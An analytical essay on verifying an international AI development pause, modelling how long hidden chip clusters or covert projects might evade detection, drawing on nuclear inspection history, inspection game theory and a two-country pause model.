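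The assumption of independence overstates the searchers' chances, because a security service good enough to prevent leaks is probably also good at hiding purchases. Suppose half of all projects are careless, with a 12 per cent monthly chance of detection, and half are careful, with a 2 per cent chance. If we applied the average of 7 per cent to every project, we would expect 18 per cent to remain hidden after two years. The true figure would be 33 per cent, and nearly all of those projects would be careful ones. Past discoveries are weak evidence about careful projects, because most of the projects that searchers catch early are careless.

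### Counting the missing chips

Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so outsiders can estimate how many exist and try to trace them. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China, without naming individual owners, and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of these, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

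A million chips is about 5 per cent of the total. A single owner probably does not hold all the missing chips, and they are even less likely to be in one place. If they were all H100s, a single site housing them would draw about 1,000 megawatts, a hundred times the level at which satellite detection becomes reliable. An owner could spread them over many sites, but each site would have its own guards, deliveries and neighbours. If each site had a 2 per cent chance of discovery per month, searchers would have an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one of ten sites in a given month.

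In another respect the bound is too low, because it covers only chips with no known owner. A government that wanted a secret project could also take chips from companies whose ownership is on record. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, which draws on permits, company documents and satellite images, accounts for only 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips. The catalogue was never meant to be complete, but an inspector starting today would know which companies to question and which buildings held a minority of the chips, but not where the rest were.

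Smuggling can make chip records highly inaccurate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Court cases and press investigations document nearly 300,000, less than half the central estimate. Most of the smuggled chips probably serve ordinary commercial purposes, but a secret project could obtain chips through the same channels.

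Tracing individual shipments is slow. In September 2026 the American research organisation C4ADS (2026) described 50 diverted shipments of restricted chips, together worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, that is fewer than 500 chips, and C4ADS published its findings between nine months and more than three years after the shipments. Customs and intelligence services may have known sooner. Still, a violator could finish a two-year project before investigators working from trade records published anything.

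Estimates of a country's total stock of AI chips are fairly good, but not precise enough to rule out a hidden project. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports that two analysts independently estimated China's stock at roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, one by adding up the chip supply and the other by inferring how many chips Chinese AI companies must be using. A 10 per cent error in that figure would be 280,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a very large secret project.

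### Plan A and its covert projects

The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed public attempt to estimate what a secret project could achieve. Its *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends a course of action called Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The recommendation is written as a story but is not presented as a forecast.

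Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the plan would work. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can audit. They then raise the permitted level of AI capability together, pausing in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most gifted humans. The two sides don't have to trust each other as long as neither can hide enough chips to get ahead.

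The model's main input is therefore the amount of computing power that a government could hide. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. A passage that a reader quoted from the scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 per cent interval) without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". This assumes that China began diverting chips a year before the agreement and that both sides were competent. The reader gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which does not account for detection after the agreement starts.

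The condition concerns only unambiguous evidence, so the United States might already strongly suspect a project of that size without being sure enough to act. Because the diversion starts a year before the agreement, some of the evidence would already be up to a year old when inspectors began their search.

In the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a follow-up list of research questions, Thomas Larsen gives the team's best guess that a tenfold cut in research computing makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8. If a second tenfold cut had the same effect, a project with a hundredth of the computing power would be 36 times slower, with a range of about 12 to 64. A takeoff that would last one year at full speed would then take about 12 years even at the low end of that range. Astral Codex Ten reports a broadly consistent result from the model, in which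 the hidden chips would need somewhat more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage.

If a hidden project took a decade, and identification and response took 8 months, inspectors would have more than nine years to find it. With even a 2 per cent chance of detection each month, they would find nine in ten such projects in that time.

The estimate of a decade depends heavily on what the hidden project is compared with. In Plan A, legal computing power keeps growing while the agreement restrains research into better algorithms, a choice that critics dispute, so the hidden chips become a tiny share of the total. Today, a million hidden chips would be about 5 per cent of the world's stock. If a leading company held a fifth of the stock, the hidden project would have a quarter as many chips and, by the same rule, would be about three times slower. A takeoff that took the company one year would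 take the project about three. That margin is much less comfortable, and it would shrink further if the project obtained better algorithms from the legal companies.

Larsen writes that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. One commenter discussing the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* guessed that, in a world that had dismantled its chip industry, espionage would have a more than 70 per cent chance of exposing a covert project, but gave no time limit. A 70 per cent chance over two years implies about 5 per cent a month, while the same chance over ten years implies only about 1 per cent a month. For a three-year project, the difference between those monthly rates would probably decide whether the threat was a deterrent.

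### What secret nuclear programmes suggest

Governments have had much more practice at hunting for secret nuclear sites. The starting dates below are approximate, since outsiders reconstructed them later.

| Programme | Work began | Discovery | Time hidden | What exposed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq's secret uranium enrichment | About 1982 | 1991 | About 9 years | A defector, and inspections after the Gulf War |
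| Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz | About 2000 | August 2002 | About 2 years | An announcement by an Iranian exile group |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow | About 2006 | September 2009 | About 3 years | Western intelligence |
| Syria's reactor near Deir ez-Zor | About 2001 | Spring 2007 | About 6 years | Photographs obtained by Israel |

The Iranian dates are when the sites became public, but Western agencies were already watching Fordow before then. The programme stayed out of public view for about 17 years if we count from Iran's first undeclared purchases instead of the start of construction at Natanz.

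Human sources mattered in several of these cases, even when satellites could see the buildings. American analysts had noticed the Syrian building but could not tell what it was for until they saw photographs from inside. A data centre disguised as something else would pose the same difficulty. Analysts may also look for the wrong thing. Iraq relied partly on calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that the United States had used in the 1940s and since abandoned, and foreign analysts did not expect anyone to return to them.

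Investigators discovered Syria's reactor after six years, which was soon enough for Israel to destroy it on 6 September 2007, before it had begun to operate. Iraq had not built a bomb after nine years, and the outside world discovered its full programme only because Iraq had invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. A nuclear programme takes so long that investigators can miss it for years and still catch it in time, but an AI project that needed two years would have succeeded long before investigators found it in the sixth.

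The comparison is too pessimistic in other ways. Commercial satellites now photograph most places far more often than spy satellites did in the 1980s. Iran could learn to make its own centrifuges, but no country can yet build a secret factory for the most advanced AI chips. A violator therefore has to take them from a supply that others can count. However, computing leaves no residue like the uranium particles that inspectors can find on a wall years later. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, judges AI research harder to detect than past weapons programmes because its only inputs with a notable physical footprint are chips and data centres, and it needs relatively few of them.

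A newly built site for 100,000 H100-equivalents would probably be discovered sooner than the Syrian reactor was, perhaps within a year or two, because it would need so much power, cooling and equipment. Early discovery is less certain for a smaller project in an existing building, for which the nuclear record, with gaps of two to nine years, may be a fair guide.

### Violations that need no new building

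A violator could avoid building a secret site by running forbidden work in a data centre it has declared to inspectors, where the construction, power use and chips are all legitimate. Iraq did something similar at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre, where secret work went on in some buildings while international inspectors regularly visited others.

Inspectors then have to work out what the chips are doing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job their chips run, with details such as the user, the model and the data, so that auditors can check what share of a company's computing power goes into making AI more capable. In their example, an agreement to slow down cuts that share from 66 per cent to 20 per cent. They argue that the basic scheme would not withstand determined cheating, but that stronger auditing could limit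 the error to about 6 per cent.

If that means 6 per cent of all the company's computing power, a company with a million H100-equivalents could misuse 60,000 without the auditors being sure of it, six times the size at which an undisguised separate site becomes easy to see from space. The forbidden work would also have started without any build-up. Detection could take days if someone reads the logs promptly, because the evidence already exists and inspectors know where to look. OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how easily weeks can pass when nobody connects the alerts.

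A change of algorithm is harder to detect because the decisive step may be an idea. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half with less than 8 H100-equivalents of computing capacity. He considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a violator would eventually need a bigger test to find out whether its ideas work at scale. That test gives inspectors their best chance of finding physical evidence, but it comes after much of the research is done.

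Before then, the search is mainly for people. Scher suggests tens of thousands as a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers worldwide who matter, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and for intelligence agencies to notice when several drop out of sight. He also recommends protected channels for whistleblowers, perhaps with rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. These methods will become much less effective if AI systems take over the research, because AI systems are easy to copy and a project that uses them needs fewer people who might reveal it.

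Better algorithms also make every other kind of violation harder to detect. If a dangerous system needs 80,000 H100-equivalents today and the requirement halves each year, it will need 10,000 in three years and 5,000 in four. By then it will be too small for satellites to find reliably, even if its owner doesn't try to hide it.

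## Setting a deadline for detection in an arms or AI agreement

Negotiators can work out how soon inspectors would have to find a project, however well hidden, for the discovery to be useful. This deadline, the response window, is the time to advantage minus the time needed for identification and response. Nuclear inspectors have worked to deadlines since the late 1970s, but those deadlines leave almost no time for identification and response.

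### The nuclear timetable

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Its 2001 safeguards glossary bases the deadline for detecting a diversion on "conversion time", the time a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. Detection should take no longer than roughly that time. The estimates of conversion time assume that the state has already built its workshops, practised on dummy material and made all the non-nuclear parts.

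| Material | Time to turn it into bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Either one in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

The goals apply to a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium.

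For metal, the detection goal is at least three times as long as the conversion time. Cochran (2005) found this puzzling in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. He considers the conversion estimate of 7 to 10 days realistic because, by his estimate, Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. Even a goal that matched the conversion time would leave too little time for the agency's staff to report to its board and the board to report to the UN Security Council, let alone for diplomatic pressure to work. If a state needs 10 days to finish and other governments need 90 days to confirm the finding and act, their response comes 80 days after the state has finished.

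An advisory group proposed the goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections. Cochran adds that tight budgets and resistance from member states keep inspections less frequent than the goals imply.

In practice the timetable leaves some safety margin. Few states have every workshop ready, so a dash for a bomb would usually take longer than the conversion time. A first bomb also falls well short of a decisive advantage, and other countries can still punish its owner with sanctions, as they have punished North Korea. An AI agreement that set its detection deadline equal to the time to advantage would have no such margin.

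A deadline also needs a detection probability, since inspectors can never be sure of meeting it. In 2001 the IAEA planned its accounting checks around a "high" detection probability of 90 per cent and a "low" one of 20 per cent. In the 2022 edition of its glossary, the IAEA describes state-specific plans whose targets can include the required probability of detecting a diversion within a set period.

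Accounting errors can make a deadline impossible to meet at a large plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel. Cochran explains that such a plant's accounts are typically off by 0.5 to 1 per cent. A pilot plant that handles 80 tonnes of fuel a year, containing about 800 kilograms of plutonium, could therefore lose 4 to 8 kilograms a year without anyone being sure that any was missing. A commercial plant ten times as large could lose enough for a bomb in about a month. Audits of AI chips are also prone to errors that can hide losses.

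### Iran's one-year margin

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran gave other governments more time to respond to a violation by limiting how fast Iran could make weapons-grade uranium. Iran accepted limits on its enrichment capacity and agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), these limits would have kept Iran's breakout time, the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, at a year or more for at least ten years. If inspectors had detected an attempt to make this material within a month, other governments would have had about eleven months to confirm it and respond.

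The margin shrank after the United States left the agreement in 2018. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 and stopped the extra monitoring in February 2021. By March 2022 American officials put the breakout time at as little as one week, and in May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency put it at "probably less than one week". Returning to the old limits would not have restored the full year, because Iran had learned to run more sophisticated centrifuges. The limits would in any case have started to expire in January 2026.

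A breakout time of a few days is less alarming when inspectors are present. The Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes* notes that the IAEA still had regular access before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran would also have had to turn the uranium into a weapon. A State Department official estimated in 2022 that this would take about a year, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said in 2023 that it would take several months.

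Since the bombing, the two parts of the margin have moved in opposite directions. American and Iranian officials say that Iran has not resumed enrichment. Middle East Eye's *US intel says war on Iran has not set back Iran's nuclear* (2026) reports that, after two months of further war in 2026, American intelligence still judged Iran to be roughly a year from a bomb. The negotiators in 2015 also wanted about a year, but their figure covered only the uranium rather than the whole weapon.

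Detection has become much harder over the same period. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors after the first strikes, and *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that by 19 November 2026, 17 months later, Iran had still not let them into the bombed sites. The agency believes that about 441 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to as much as 60 per cent remains in the country, and its traditional goal for such material is detection within one month. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the agency is also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 and has not let it inspect. Foreign intelligence agencies are presumably watching, but a year's margin is of little use if a dash could go unnoticed for most of that year.

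From the beginning, the one-year figure also depended on Iran using its declared plants, but the American government thought Iran more likely to use secret ones. A breakout time for AI calculated only from declared data centres would have the same flaw.

### Inspections when late detection counts as failure

An inspector who visits on the first of every month will never catch a violator who needs ten days and starts on the second. If the visits come at random, once a month on average, there is a 28 per cent chance that at least one falls within any given ten days.

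Mathematicians model the problem of timely detection as an inspection game, in which an inspector with a limited number of visits faces a violator who plans around them. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) classifies these games by the effect of delayed detection. In "playing for time" games, such as the one in *Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005), the violator gains a little more with every extra day before detection. In "critical time" games, which include a race for a decisive advantage, detection after a deadline counts as failure. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus, 2001) examines when inspections with such a deadline deter violators, meaning that they can expect to gain less from cheating than from complying.

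A small example shows why the violator's knowledge of the schedule matters. Suppose that an agreement lasts two months and allows one inspection. A violation takes one month, an inspection in that month always catches it, and the penalty is as large as the prize. The inspector visits in the first month with probability p. A violator who cheats at once expects (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, of the prize. A violator who waits will know in the second month whether the inspection has already happened. If it has, the violator can cheat safely, and if not, the violator complies, so waiting yields an expected p of the prize. The inspector does best by choosing p = 1/3, which makes the two options equal and leaves the violator expecting a third of the prize.

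Now suppose the inspection is invisible, perhaps because the inspector reads a remote sensor. If the inspector chooses each month with equal probability, cheating in either one is worth nothing on average, so the same single inspection removes the incentive to cheat.

This is the simplest case of a game that the mathematician Melvin Dresher introduced. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel 2016) extends the game to repeated violations with different rewards. By von Stengel's formula, a violator who intends to cheat once can still expect 18 per cent of the prize under six visible inspections over twelve months, because it can count the visits and wait for them to run out. An AI agreement can avoid this problem by keeping the chance of discovery the same every month, whatever happened the month before.

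### A pause between two countries

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, makes that assumption in a model of a pause in AI development, which he bases on the AI Futures Project's Plan A. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to stop making their AI more capable for 36 months while continuing safety research. The risk is that the follower secretly resumes work and overtakes the leader during the pause. If the leader finds out in time, it restarts its own programme.

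The follower advances through its own research and by absorbing ideas from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Once the leader stops, there is less and less left to absorb. Suppose the follower's own research closes an amount a of the gap each month, and diffusion closes a fraction d of whatever gap remains. Starting from a gap of L, it catches up after

(1/d) ln(1 + dL/a)

months. If diffusion at first contributes four times as much as the follower's own research, so that dL/a is 4, catching up takes about twice as long as the original lead. In Gan's fuller calculation, where research also speeds up as AI improves, a follower six months behind needs 12 months.

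The leader keeps its lead if

detection time + response time < catch-up time,

or if the pause is due to end before the follower catches up. This is the same deadline as the response window, with catch-up time as the time to advantage and no allowance for identification.

### How much monitoring deters a breakout

Whether the follower cheats depends on four payoffs, which are the same for both countries in Gan's example.

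| Payoff | Situation | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T | A country breaks out and its rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| C | Both countries keep to the pause | 2.5 |
| R | Both countries race, with or without a failed agreement first | 1.0 |
| S | A country keeps waiting while its rival advances | 0.6 |

These values come from simple assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Control of the technology adds 4 for a country that holds it alone, or 2 for each if they share it. A pause has a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and lowers each country's payoff by 0.2, so C is 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. A race has a 40 per cent risk and lowers the payoff by 0.8, so R is 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0.

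Let m be the average number of findings per month that monitoring would produce if a country were cheating, and w the response window in months. The chance that no finding arrives in time is e^(−mw). Cheating then pays T, while a timely finding reduces the cheat's payoff to R. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

C ≥ e^(−mw)T + (1 − e^(−mw))R,

which rearranges to

m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w.

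With Gan's payoffs, the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. A 12-month window therefore requires 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. This rate is close to the 3 per cent monthly chance used earlier for a hidden project already in operation, and gives only a 32 per cent chance of detecting the breakout in time.

Such a small chance is enough because the cheat would lose more from a failed breakout than it would gain from a successful one. Success adds 0.7 to the value of the pause, and failure subtracts 1.5. Putting these figures into the earlier condition for the case where no punishment survives the advantage, q ≥ 1/(1 + P/G), gives the same 32 per cent. The only punishment is a return to the race that the countries would have run without an agreement. Iklé would have called this a restorative measure and expected little from it. It deters cheating in Gan's example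 because the cheat also values the pause, which ends if the breakout is discovered in time.

At this threshold, a breakout still has a 68 per cent chance of success. That does no harm as long as the follower is deterred, but the monitoring leaves no margin for misjudging how much the follower values a breakout. If it privately values an unanswered breakout at 3.5 instead of 3.2, cheating is worth about 2.7 to it and complying 2.5, so it will cheat and probably succeed.

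A government could instead insist that a breakout have a low chance of success. To keep that chance below 10 per cent with a 12-month window, m must be at least ln(10)/12, or 0.19 findings a month, six times the amount needed to deter. The countries in the example would refuse to pay for this, because monitoring costs each of them 27 times m and the pause is worth only 1.5 more than the race. Neither will accept m above 1.5/27, or 0.056. Even at that rate, a breakout at the start of the pause would have a 51 per cent chance of success.

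### Why the deadline has to tighten

Capability does not advance during the pause, but both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the pace of research. A follower that starts cheating in month 24 has the same gap to close as in month 0, but with sixteen times the computing power and four times the research capacity. The time it needs to catch up falls from 12 months if it starts cheating at the beginning of the pause to 8.6 months if it starts in month 12 and 5.7 months if it starts in month 24.

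A fixed deadline therefore fails. A ten-month deadline for detecting any breakout looks safe when the parties sign, but if the follower cheats a year later, inspectors could meet it and still be more than a month too late.

The next table uses Gan's catch-up times. The first column of monitoring rates is his, and the other two columns apply his formulas to a case where identification and response together take two months.

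| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings a month to deter, no delay | To deter, two-month delay | For 90% timely detection, two-month delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.038 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 0.046 | 0.28 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 0.058 | 0.35 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 0.075 | 0.45 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.102 | 0.62 |

With no delay, deterring a breakout requires a monitoring level above 0.056 once the window falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9. Monitoring above 0.056 could still deter a breakout, but it costs so much that the countries would rather race. At month 24, for example, the pause is worth 0.7 to each country after monitoring costs, while the race is worth 1.0.

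Each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months, because catch-up time falls by about a quarter of a month with each month of the pause. Cooperation lasts until month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart its programme, and until month 10.9 if it needs two.

#### Counting identification time

The delay in Gan's model covers only the restart. The model has one possible culprit and no false findings, so the leader knows whom to blame as soon as it detects anything. In practice, inspectors might find unexplained chips running in the follower's territory without knowing whether they belong to the government, a company acting alone or a thief. A month spent identifying the culprit uses up as much of the window as a month spent restarting. Gan does not extend the model in this way, but his results for one and two months of delay apply equally well to identification.

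The window starts at 12 months and must be at least 6.9 months. By the same reasoning, the agreement can start only if identification and response together take no more than 5.1 months. If a state became privately confident of who was responsible within about a month, as in the WannaCry case, it would have about four months to respond. The agreement could not start if the state waited seven months to make a formal accusation before responding, as the United States did in that case.

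Halving the cost of monitoring shortens the required window to 3.4 months, so the delays could total about eight and a half months at the start. At that cost and with no delay, cooperation would last until month 31.8, when too little of the pause would remain for a breakout to succeed before its scheduled end. Doubling the cost makes any agreement impossible. These costs include only money and effort, not the secrets that inspectors might learn.

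In the model, cooperation lasts until month 25.5 if both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, because the pause becomes safer and therefore worth more to them. Halving the rate at which the follower absorbs the leader's ideas also helps, by lengthening the follower's initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan calls the payoffs illustrative and says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, but the results are sensitive to these payoffs. If an unanswered breakout were worth 4 instead of 3.2, all else equal, the countries could not afford enough monitoring even on the first day. If it were worth 10, deterrence would require an 83 per cent chance of timely detection and nearly three times as much monitoring as the countries could afford. A government that believes it is racing for a decisive advantage may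 well value success that highly, so the 32 per cent figure should not reassure anyone about such a race.

The last month of cooperation barely changes, from 18.9 to 19.1, when the length of the AI takeoff doubles from 18 months to 36, but it falls to 10.9 if computing power doubles every three months instead of six. Even when an agreement is feasible, the countries may not keep it. In the model, both will race if each expects the other to cheat.

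#### False alarms

The model has no false alarms, but the IAEA usually sets its statistical tests to allow a false alarm up to 5 per cent of the time. Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus treat false alarms as harmful to both sides.

Suppose that AI audits have a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each month, and would produce an average of 0.032 true findings a month if the follower were cheating. If the leader puts the chance of cheating at one in ten, it should expect about three-quarters of alarms to be false. Over a 36-month pause, there is a 30 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, so a leader that ended the pause at every alarm would often destroy an agreement that the follower was keeping. Investigating first avoids this, but if the investigation took two months, cooperation would be feasible only until month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

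A third country would lengthen the delay, because missing chips might then belong to either of two suspects. Restarting would also end the pause for the innocent country, so the leader might want more certainty before acting.

#### When overtaking is not decisive

The model assumes that the leader loses its position when the follower passes it during the halt, but Gan's own simulation gives a reason to doubt this. If the follower cheats from the start and the leader stays halted for all 36 months, the follower passes it. The leader then restarts and still reaches AI better than top human experts first, in month 39.6. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's pace at the same level of capability. The 12-month window is right only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower can use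 it to attack.

Gan also assumes that the follower secretly advances its whole national programme. A project that had to hide from inspectors would probably have far fewer chips, which is why the AI Futures Project expects such a project to need about a decade under Plan A. It would be slower than Gan's follower but also harder to find. An agreement that controlled the supply of new chips would also slow Gan's clock, because the clock depends on growth in the computing power a cheater can use.

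#### Rivals that are nearly equal

The baseline follower takes so long to catch up because it depends on diffusion for 81 per cent of its initial progress. A follower that has as much computing power as the leader and relies on its own research would erase a six-month lead in 4.4 months. Deterring such a follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is unaffordable at the baseline cost but affordable if that cost is halved.

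Gan calculates how large a lead an agreement needs at the baseline cost if the follower relies entirely on its own research. The lead must be 11.6 months if the two countries have equal computing power, 7.3 months if the follower has half as much, and 4.9 months if it has a quarter. The four-month gap between the best American and Chinese models on one benchmark would be too short in all three cases, though Chinese developers also learn from American work.

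If the two countries are exactly level, whichever one cheats is ahead immediately, and the deadline depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If a lead equal to six months of full-speed progress is decisive, no agreement is possible. If the decisive lead is twelve months, cooperation can last until month 12.4, and if it is eighteen, until month 22.8.

The leader may also be tempted to break the pause. Gan assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. If growing computing power shortens that window as well, cooperation ends in month 12.4 instead of month 18.9. Cooperation also ends sooner if the two sides have unequal prospects. If the leader could expect 55 per cent of the control after a race, the follower would gain less from the pause and be more tempted to break it, and cooperation would end in month 10.8.

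#### When responding is too dangerous

Deterrence in the model depends on the leader's willingness to resume racing. In the baseline, the threat to do so is credible because racing is worth 1.0 to the leader and waiting is worth 0.6. But if the race carried a 60 per cent risk of catastrophe instead of 40 per cent, racing would be worth only 0.4, and the leader would do better to let the follower go ahead. The follower can work this out, so no amount of monitoring would deter it.

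Gan's model assumes a more dangerous scenario. In his simulations, racing from the start carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 2.3 per cent for a pause that both sides keep to the end. At those risks, the threat to restart the race is not believable until 6.1 months have passed and safety research has made a race less deadly. By month 10.4, the shrinking window has made monitoring too expensive, so the agreement can deter a breakout for only about four months.

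Lower risks do not solve the problem. If a race carries a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe, the leader's threat is believable from the first day, but avoiding the race is worth less, so the countries will pay for less monitoring. Cooperation then lasts 0.1 months at the baseline cost and 5.3 months at half that cost. In Gan's game, the leader can only restart its own project or keep waiting. If it could stop the follower's project without restarting its own, for example by sabotage, its threat would not depend on its willingness to join such a dangerous race.

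## Whether to act before the culprit is known for certain

A government that can sabotage a rival's project without restarting its own still has to decide how sure it must be of the culprit before it acts. If it acts on weak evidence, it may attack an innocent country and leave the real project running, but if it waits for strong evidence, the project may succeed first. Statisticians have a standard method for deciding when to stop gathering evidence, and adding a deadline to it shows how much certainty a government has time to wait for.

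### How long each level of confidence takes

The statistician Abraham Wald developed sequential testing during the Second World War, when American factories needed to check weapons without wasting too many of them. The inspector tests one item at a time and stops as soon as the results are strong enough to accept or reject the batch. For given error rates, this takes fewer tests on average than fixing the number in advance.

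Investigators comparing two suspects can work the same way. They can express their confidence in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that one suspect is guilty divided by the probability that the other is. Two equally likely suspects give log-odds of zero, and each independent clue adds to the total or subtracts from it. If the evidence adds 0.5 a month in favour of the true culprit, reaching confidence p takes

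ln[p/(1 − p)] / 0.5 months.

It takes about 2.8 months to reach 80 per cent confidence, 5.9 to reach 95 per cent and 9.2 to reach 99 per cent. Going from 95 to 99 per cent takes about 3.3 months, more than half the time needed to reach 95 per cent.

The time needed also depends heavily on whom investigators suspect at the start. If they begin 90 per cent sure that a familiar opponent is responsible, and are right, they reach 95 per cent in about six weeks. If the true culprit is a country they rated at 10 per cent, they need more than ten months. A planted clue that shifts the log-odds by one unit toward the wrong suspect delays them by two months.

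### The price of each mistake

Suppose inspectors discover that enough chips for a dangerous project have gone missing, and only two countries could have taken them. The project will succeed in eight months, and sabotage takes two months to arrange, so the government has six months to decide whom to target. This is close to the window in Gan's model about two years into a pause.

In this example, the government loses 100 if the project succeeds and another 100 if it attacks the wrong country. A mistaken attack therefore means a loss of 200, because the real project also succeeds. The table compares three fixed standards of proof with a policy of waiting the full six months and then acting against whichever suspect looks guiltier.

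| Standard of proof | Months needed if evidence is steady | Expected loss if steady | Chance of meeting it in six months if uneven | Expected loss if uneven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 2.8 | 40 | 99% | 41 |
| 95% | 5.9 | 10 | 69% | 38 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 | 36% | 65 |
| Balance of evidence at six months | 6.0 | 9 | Always | 22 |

With steady evidence, a government that requires 95 per cent confidence reaches it a few days before the window closes, while one that insists on 99 per cent never acts. Real evidence comes unevenly, so the last two columns assume many small, independent clues that still add 0.5 a month on average, but with a standard deviation of 1. The 95 per cent standard then fails nearly a third of the time and does hardly better than the 80 per cent one. The government does best by using all six months and accepting whatever confidence it has at the end.

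Wald's test has no deadline, so its standard of proof can stay fixed. With a deadline, the standard should fall to the point where acting costs no more than doing nothing. If a mistaken attack costs W and the project's success costs L, acting on confidence p has an expected cost of (1 − p)(W + L), and doing nothing costs L. The government should act at the deadline if

p > W / (W + L).

If a mistaken attack would be as bad as the project's success, the government can act once it thinks a suspect is more likely than not to be guilty. If a mistaken attack would be four times as bad, the government needs to be 80 per cent sure.

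Governments rarely know the deadline, though. Suppose the project could succeed at any time, after 12 months on average, that evidence arrives at a steady rate, and that sabotage takes effect immediately. If a mistaken attack would do as much harm as the project's success, the government should act after about 5 months, when it is 92 per cent confident of the culprit. If the average is 3 months, it should act after 2.4 months, at 77 per cent confidence. If the average is 12 months but a mistaken attack would do four times as much harm as the project's success, it should wait 7 months and reach 97 per cent.

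These numbers depend on how bad each outcome would be, which governments would struggle to agree on. A mistaken cyberattack on a data centre might cause a diplomatic quarrel, while a mistaken missile strike could start a war. The United States came close to a mistake of this kind in 1998, when intruders broke into American military computers during preparations for possible action against Iraq. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

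### When better evidence weakens the threat

That episode appears in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020), which also shows that pursuing too much certainty can weaken deterrence even when doing so takes no time. Its main model has several possible attackers and one defender, who sees an ambiguous signal and decides whether to retaliate and against whom. A simpler example with one attacker is enough to show the effect.

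In the example, the attacker gains a third as much from an attack as it would lose from retaliation. The defender wants to retaliate only if it is at least 50 per cent sure that an attack has happened. A suspicious signal, such as traffic from a North Korean server, appears after three-quarters of attacks, but also a quarter of the time when nobody has attacked.

If the attacker strikes with probability p, a defender who sees the signal should put the chance of a real attack at 3p/(1 + 2p). In equilibrium that chance is one half. If it were higher, the defender would always retaliate and the attacker would do better not to strike, while if it were lower, the defender would never retaliate and the attacker would always strike. The equilibrium value of p is therefore 1/4.

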